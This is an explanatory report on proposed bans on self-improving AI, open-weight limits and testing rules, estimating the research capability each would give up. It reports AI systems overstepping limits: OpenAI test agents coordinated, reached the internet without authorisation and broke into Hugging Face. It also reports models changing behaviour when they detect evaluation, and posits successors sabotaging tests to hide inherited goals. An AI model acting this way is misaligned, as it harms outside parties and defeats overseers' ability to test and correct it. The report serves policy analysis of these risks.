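# Bans on self-modifying, open-weight and untested AI systems, and the capability they give up

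## The three restrictions and how to count their cost

Companies build large AI models in stages, from collecting text to serving customers or publishing the finished model. Lawmakers, campaigners and some of the companies themselves have proposed restricting parts of this process. Some proposals would ban AI systems from improving themselves or building their successors. Others would stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, which are the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. A third group would keep a model out of use until people independent of its maker have tested it. Each proposal addresses a hazard but would also deprive some people of something useful. How much they would lose depends on which stage is restricted and what people could still do afterwards.

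### From training to release

A model's weights start out as random numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights to make later guesses more accurate. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes in all. Afterwards it could answer questions, summarise and translate to some extent, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. Today's frontier models, the most capable of their time, go through the same stage at a far larger scale, and a single run can last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

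Next comes fine-tuning, in which developers train the finished model further on a smaller body of data to change what it does. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write a review to match a given star rating. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, much recent progress comes from this phase, which the industry calls post-training. In one common form, the model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the score (the "reward") determines how the weights change.

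Staff then evaluate the model by running structured tests of what it can do and what it tends to do. If the results satisfy them, they deploy it, usually inside the company first. A public release can be a hosted service, where the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send requests to the model, or an open-weight release, where anyone can download the weights.

| Stage | What happens | Restriction that would bite |
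|---|---|---|
| Research and design | People and AI systems choose methods, write code and run experiments | Ban on self-improvement |
| Training and fine-tuning | Data and rewards shape the weights | Ban on self-improvement, if AI controls the data, rewards or method |
| Evaluation | Staff or outsiders test the model | Testing requirement |
| Internal deployment | The company puts the model to work on its own projects | Ban on self-improvement, if the model works on its successor; testing requirement, if the rule reaches this far |
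| Hosted release | Customers use the model through the company | Testing requirement |
| Open-weight release | Anyone downloads the weights | Limit on open weights; testing requirement |

Internal deployment differs from public release because a company's own AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools) work on the code and computers that will produce its next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Outsiders see little of this work, because the reports that companies publish describe a model at its public release and leave out how much research it had already done. A rule that required tests only before public release would therefore let the newest systems work untested where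 they have the most influence over their successors.

Testing also carries risks. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity evaluations to about 1,200 internal agents that were meant to work in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' models and data.

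### Four steps of self-modification

Self-modification means that an AI system changes its own code, weights, training data or objectives. Most current writing describes a process more spread out than a single program rewriting itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-improvement as a property of the whole arrangement of AI systems and research work. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, through better code and designs, better data, or many agents dividing up the labour. The important factor for a law is how much of this process people still control, which can be described in four steps.

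At step 1, people decide what to build and an AI system writes the code. This is ordinary practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

In step 2, AI chooses the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment to test them, and shared their findings. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the project is stronger evidence that AI can do this kind of work than that the work was useful.

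At step 3, AI changes its own training, or its successor's, by writing or filtering the training data, supplying the reward, or altering the training method. Pistillo and colleagues judge that leading companies are close to having AI carry out all such work, though people still approve large runs.

In step 4, AI systems set the research goals, build the next model, test it and authorise its use without people, and that model then does the same. This loop is usually called full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic said of it that "we are not there yet".

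A company can take these steps out of order. Models already routinely supply training data and rewards (step 3), while their choice of experiments (step 2) remains patchy. For a finer scale, the research group Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Anthropic applied the same levels to its own work and found that Claude "leads" 26% of it, which means Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve. Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude operated with full autonomy.

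Definitions differ at the top of the scale. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, starts the highest level at the point where a system picks its own research objectives. Pistillo and colleagues also require that people have stopped reviewing the work and authorising decisions. A system could meet the looser definition and still need a person's approval before its successor went into use.

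A lawmaker has to pick one of these lines. A ban at step 3 would catch work that companies do every day, whereas a ban at step 4 would, on Anthropic's figures, catch nothing yet. Company-wide averages may hide an exception, since one research project could run entirely on AI-led tasks while people stay involved in most others. It is also possible to overestimate AI's autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI strengthens the assistance, and that the process can sustain itself without people. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two.

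### The hazard behind each restriction

Bans on self-improvement are meant to prevent people from losing control of AI. If a model with goals its makers did not intend helps train and test its successor, it could pass those goals on and sabotage the tests that would expose them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", in which models become more capable with each generation while people understand less of what is going on.

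The hazard of open weights is misuse that nobody can reverse. Once others have copied the weights, the publisher cannot delete the copies, correct a fault in them or cut off a user who does harm, as it could with a hosted service. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. A company that withholds its weights can still publish them later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers rely on layers of safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, but the publisher controls only the training safeguards once other people run the model on their own machines.

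Testing rules address unknown behaviour. Nobody can determine a model's abilities and habits by inspecting its weights, so without tests people discover them only in use, when they may already have hurt someone. However, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, which makes a pass weaker evidence than it looks.

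### Origins, 1965 to 2025

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument about self-improvement its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when quoting the passage in *Technological Singularity*. Good also held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so his paper raised both the hazard and what people would lose by avoiding it.

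Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chan and colleagues say it depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds research labour, but discoveries get harder to find as research advances. If *r* is above 1, the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty and progress accelerates. At 1 the pace holds steady, and below 1 progress slows. Central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean progress accelerates once AI does all the research. But these estimates rest on little data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the process.

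When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model's weights because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead, then a somewhat larger one in May, when it also gave the full model to selected partners in AI and security research. OpenAI released the full model to the public after nine months. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about open weights in general, since GPT-2 often needed several tries to produce a good passage. OpenAI also acknowledged from the start that other researchers could rebuild the model, so withholding it could only delay wider access.

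In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a restriction much earlier in the sequence. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It also called for independent experts to audit shared safety rules during the pause, but the laboratories kept training.

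The Future of Life Institute's later appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, had no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell's reading holds if developers can meet the conditions, but the prohibition has no end if they cannot or if no one has the authority to declare the conditions met.

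### Forfeited capability

Forfeited capability is the capability people would have had without a restriction and cannot get by other legal means. A ban therefore forfeits little if nobody was about to build what it prohibits, or if a good legal substitute exists.

The loss can be a delay. If a new medicine spends an extra year in trials, patients lose a year of whatever good it would have done. Some users can also lose access. When a shop stops selling a strong painkiller over the counter, patients with a prescription still get it, but everyone else has to use something weaker. Or the loss can be permanent. If a school forbids cameras at its play, the parents never get those pictures, even if the school drops the rule next year. The technologies that the pause letter gives as examples of ones society has halted, such as human cloning, would count as permanent losses only for as long as the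 halt lasts.

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 shows how one decision can impose different losses on different people, even though none of these losses was permanent. Between May and November 2019, only OpenAI's partners could study the full model, which was a loss of access for other researchers. The general public faced a delay of nine months, or less for anyone content with the larger models that other groups began releasing in August.

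A testing requirement mostly delays a model's release by about as long as the tests take, but if a small developer cannot afford the tests, its users never get the model. Limits on open weights most affect people who need to run or alter a model themselves, for whom a hosted service is a poor substitute. For self-improvement, Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could bring forward benefits such as medical cures "by years or decades", though progress at the present pace would eventually help deliver them too. On that view, a ban would postpone the cures, by much less if *r* turned out to be below 1, and patients who died in the meantime would never receive them.

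## What AI systems already contribute to building AI

The capability lost to a ban on self-improvement depends on how much AI systems already contribute to building new ones. Researchers have published several systems that improve part of themselves or part of another model's training, and their papers show which tasks the AI does and which people still do. The effect is much bigger inside the large AI companies, but outsiders can check far less of it.

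### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof requirement and tests each change instead.

Their system begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then has four steps:

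1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores below its parent.

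After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, which involve fixing real bugs in open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a human programmer might have made, such as better tools for editing files and ways to handle long inputs. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made every change, and another in which each new agent could build only on the latest one. Both did worse, so it helped that agents got better at modifying themselves and that the full system kept old designs that looked unpromising at first.

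The language model's weights never changed, the agents could not alter the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, and people chose the tests. Zhang and colleagues envisaged agents that retrain their own model but left this for later because training is expensive. They also assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, which is plausible for small changes to a code base but much less certain for research in general.

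Systems from 2026 loosen some of these limits. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents goes further and lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, with gains in more than one field, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

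The original scores are low by current standards. Anthropic notes in its June 2026 report that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to almost 100% within two years. If a ban had stopped only this system in 2025, programmers would have lost little, because newer models soon did better. But AI also helped build those newer models, so a broad ban would have slowed their development too.

### SEAL

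*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a paper from researchers at MIT, presents SEAL, a method that changes the model's weights. The researchers give the model a passage to learn, and the model writes a "self-edit", which is new training text based on the passage and, optionally, settings such as the learning rate (how far each example shifts the weights). Ordinary fine-tuning then updates the weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without access to it. If a self-edit led to good answers, further training makes the model more likely to write others like it.

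Fine-tuning on the plain passage gave 33.5% correct answers, while fine-tuning on self-edits gave 47.0% after the model had practised writing them. The model's own training text also worked better than text from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This matters because companies spend heavily on preparing training data, and here a model learned to prepare its own with only a score as feedback.

People still chose the passages, the questions and the procedure that turns a self-edit into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up from January 2026, has the same limit. A self-edit could be any code, including code that gathers data or rebuilds the software around the model, but that leaves too many possibilities to search and test. Both projects therefore let the model choose only data and settings. Whether a ban would cover such work depends on how the law defines self-improvement,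 since the model changes its own weights but people decide what it learns and why.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves code for any goal that a computer can score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user describes the problem in words and supplies a first program, usually a naive one. The user also typically supplies an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate. Language models then alter some of the better programs from the pool of those found so far, the evaluator scores the results, and the best are added to the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

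In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chips that train its Gemini models, 23% faster on average. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time, which limited how much a faster version could save overall. A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a run that takes months and thousands of chips, and unlike the gains from the other two systems, it fed directly into a leading company's next model. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its changes, so Gemini models helped in a small way to speed up Gemini's own training.

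People still have to choose the loop's goal and notice when the evaluator rewards the wrong thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that mathematicians and other specialists spent months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid answers. Engineers have since put AlphaEvolve to more uses, such as improving code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The method has also spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a free version that can run on open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. A ban that covered this kind of search would therefore take away a general tool for improving software, and it would have to apply to far more people than the staff of a few companies.

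### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's June 2026 report is the fullest account a company has given of its own use of AI. It tracks how many lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared code base per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code, not just suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

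In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such estimates. In an early 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, software developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI than on tasks without it, although they believed AI had sped them up (METR, February 2026). METR thinks AI does speed developers up now, but its newer data are weak because a cut in pay for participants changed who volunteered, and METR could not reliably time people who had several agents working at once.

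Tests with a fixed goal give more reliable measurements. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The agents that worked on the supervision problem in AI safety also did well on the measure people had set, which was how much of the gap they closed between a weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

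Anthropic's evidence on judgement is weaker. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It favoured the best model's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Only the trend is informative, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly and left the grading to a Claude model. Anthropic itself says large gaps remain in choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

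### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, read, plan experiments and argue about results. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, tried to convert one figure into the other with a standard model from economics. It assumes that research output depends on both code and other work. If coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output rises by a factor *M* while the other work stays the same, then research output rises by

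*U* = *M*^*β*

Kwa takes *β* to be one half, so an eightfold rise in code gives *U* = √8, or about 2.8. In the model, code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 whether code is assumed to be a somewhat better or worse substitute. If it is a poor substitute, people move their time from coding to other tasks, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could have produced eight times the code. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because people then spend nearly all their time coding.

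The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines with AI for a comparable task. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times. Kwa also assumes that AI helps more with routine code than with code where mistakes are serious, and the two assumptions together reduce the gain to a factor of about 2. People may also be using AI to write a lot of code that adds little and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is a factor of about 2.5, though Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

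Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. That is compatible with Kwa's figure, which concerns how much researchers get done, because progress also depends on computing power.

### METR's assessment

METR later looked for the effect in Anthropic's own records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR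 took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

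In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that data from unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress was steady except for one jump when Mythos Preview arrived. Someone with access only to public releases could have explained the data that way. He also recalls that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations produced the finding.

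METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It also found that AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". So the speed-up METR measured comes mostly from AI working under human direction.

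Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that largely on trust as well.

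METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research by then. METR published this criticism despite an incentive to be lenient, since criticising a company could lose it access later.

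The assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence about how much of that speedup a ban would undo. The evidence is also limited to one company and to tasks with clear answers.

### Computing power as a limit

A researcher with a promising idea has to run experiments to find out whether it works, and those take computing power. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast and the company has no more chips than before, many of their ideas will wait in a queue. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for this, in which the pace of research is proportional to

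labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing power stayed constant, the 2.8-fold increase in research labour that Kwa estimates would multiply the overall pace by only 1.77. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much research labour has increased. Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the methods. Training compute has not been growing faster than before, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the figure today may be nearer ten, because the easiest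 discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The similarity is suggestive, but self-reports have been misleading before, and Cotra calls her own estimate very uncertain.

In both calculations, scarce computing power cancels most of the gain from AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in computing power also deserves part of the credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more computing power for *experiments*. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and computing power grow by the same factor, computing power contributes 45% of the gain. Tadepalli estimates that AI's own share of the acceleration then drops below half, which he takes as a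 reason to regulate research compute.

However, AI's direct share of the acceleration may understate how much a ban on AI research labour would undo. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI made its researchers faster, a ban would leave it with more chips than its people could keep busy, so it would lose some of the chips' value as well as the labour. The size of this additional loss depends on whether the company would have bought the chips anyway, which cannot be determined from published figures.

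### Where the models still fall short

Epoch AI tested how well models do its own staff's work. Its researchers took tasks from their normal jobs, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded the results by hand as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score automatically, which can make models look more useful than they are. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks.

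Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to decide which experiments are worth running.

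These results do not contradict METR's. Epoch AI asked whether a model could replace an employee, and a tool can double a team's pace without being able to replace anyone on it. Epoch's tasks are also only a rough guide to the work at Anthropic, because Epoch's staff study AI but do not train frontier models. A separate Epoch test used work closer to Anthropic's and led to the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

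Scores on such tests can change quickly. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to hand over his own job to AI, it failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median estimate for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

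The group brought its forecasts forward much more sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

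Their main reason was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast is therefore an interpretation of evidence like METR's and should not count as a second measurement. It also extends a trend from well-specified tasks to open-ended judgement, which Epoch AI found lacking. If the forecast is right, though, a ban that gives up little capability in 2026 could give up a great deal in 2028, when the hazard it is meant to prevent would also be greater.

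### Two illustrations of the cost

Two short calculations give a sense of scale. They are illustrations and not forecasts.

For the first, suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by *s*, and a ban lasting a time *T* returns research to its old pace. During the ban, people make the progress that they could have made with AI in a time *T*/*s*. The ban therefore costs

*T* − *T*/*s* = *T*(1 − 1/*s*)

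of progress at the accelerated pace. If *s* is 2 and the ban lasts 12 months, the cost is 6 months. Researchers would finish the year where they could have been in June, and after the ban it would take them another six months with AI to reach the point they had missed.

The uncertainty about *s* matters a good deal, as the same 12-month ban shows under different assumptions:

| Assumption | *s* | Cost of a 12-month ban |
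|---|---|---|
| Low figure that would not surprise METR, all due to AI | 1.3 | 2.8 months |
| Doubled pace, half of the increase due to AI | 1.5 | 4 months |
| Doubled pace, 80% of the increase due to AI | 1.8 | 5.3 months |
| Doubled pace, all due to AI | 2 | 6 months |
| High figure that would not surprise METR, all due to AI | 3 | 8 months |

The formula treats *s* as constant. The loss would be larger than the table shows if AI would have sped up research by a growing amount during the year, and smaller if the easy gains were about to run out.

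The second calculation accounts for bottlenecks. Suppose AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, with 5 for the first half and 50 for the second, so the overall pace is 1.82 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double. On these assumptions, a 12-month ban would set the work back 5.4 months, and making AI even faster at its half would add little to that delay.

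Real research projects probably don't all need code and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa points out that if they did, code output at Anthropic could at most have doubled. It actually rose eightfold. Either researchers can substitute extra code for other work, or much of the new code is of little use. In Kwa's model, which allows substitution, the same tenfold speed-up on half the work would multiply research output by √10, or about 3.2.

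These losses would occur only under a ban broad enough to stop the work that AI does now, such as choosing experiments or preparing training data. A ban on full recursive self-improvement alone would give up almost no capability at present. The broader ban would also slow safety research, including projects like the one on supervising stronger models.

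## Proposals to prohibit self-improving AI

The losses from a ban on self-improving AI depend heavily on how much AI research it covers, so lawmakers who want one have to decide how much to forbid. The proposals in Britain, the US Congress and California each cover a different range of research, and some have so far appeared only in outline. None had become law by early December 2026.

### *A Narrow Path* and the British bill

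In October 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against superintelligent AI, published *A Narrow Path*, an early template for bans on self-improving AI. The policy paper aimed to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, so that governments could set up international institutions and scientists could learn how to keep such systems under control. It asked governments to ban superintelligence itself and also things that might lead to it, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to break out of the environment they run in.

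ControlAI later drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK parliament in 2026. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would ban systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Anyone who developed one in the UK could face a large fine or prison. The government would also have to seek an international agreement aimed at a worldwide ban. The report mentions no condition that would end the UK ban.

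Nobody has shown that an existing system could do what the definition describes, so the definition alone would take nothing away from today's users. It would be hard to enforce in time, though. A company that trained a model and then found that it could defeat the authorities would already have built what the law forbids, and the test that revealed this might itself be dangerous. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors" to superintelligence. This could restrict a great deal of current research if regulators counted AI that helps to build AI as a precursor, but very little if they counted only the last step before superintelligence.

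The bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic US representative from California, described a more detailed ban to CNBC in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, retells CNBC's report, which was based on a summary from Khanna, and notes that her own outlet had not seen the bill. The bill's exact wording could therefore differ from press accounts.

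The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The bans would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. The bill would also create a federal agency focused on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This agency would license the training and deployment of models, set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips the companies use. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

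The criminal penalties apply to individuals. It would be a crime for an employee to disable safeguards, logging, containment or a kill switch, or for anyone to knowingly deploy a system without authorisation. The bill would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy a model that wipes out civilian populations. Stan lists no separate penalty for running a self-improving system inside a company. The offence of unauthorised deployment might cover this if "deploy" includes internal use, and an agency that licenses training could presumably refuse a licence.

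The agency does not exist yet, so the ban would last at least until officials had set it up and written its rules. If that took two years and the ban covered everything AI now does in AI research, the formula from the previous section gives a loss of 12 months of progress, assuming AI has doubled the pace of research. If the ban covered only systems that work without people, companies would lose nothing until they could build one.

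At the end of September, Khanna was planning to introduce the bill but had not yet done so. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already put forward a broader bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, MeriTalk reports.

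### SB 11 in California

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 11 on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says it "would impose an outright moratorium". The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the bill as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. His companion measure would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) presents the moratorium as part of a package with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

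The San Francisco Focal gives no length for the pause, no condition for ending it, no list of the companies covered and no penalty. These details would largely determine how much the pause set back research. Companies could plan around a pause with a fixed end date, but one that ended only when regulators were satisfied could last indefinitely.

SB 11 was one of 21 bills on AI that California lawmakers introduced that day. They can move forward when the legislature returns in January, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Two of the others have stronger backing. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors both AB 1, which would tighten California's existing AI safety law, and SB 27, which would let the state limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which also sponsors both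 bills, expects them to be the most significant AI policy proposals of the next few months, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Congress could also override a California moratorium. Members of both parties have circulated a draft of a Great American AI Act, which would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including a moratorium on self-improving AI. However, nobody had formally introduced the draft when the California bills appeared.

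### A freeze at today's level

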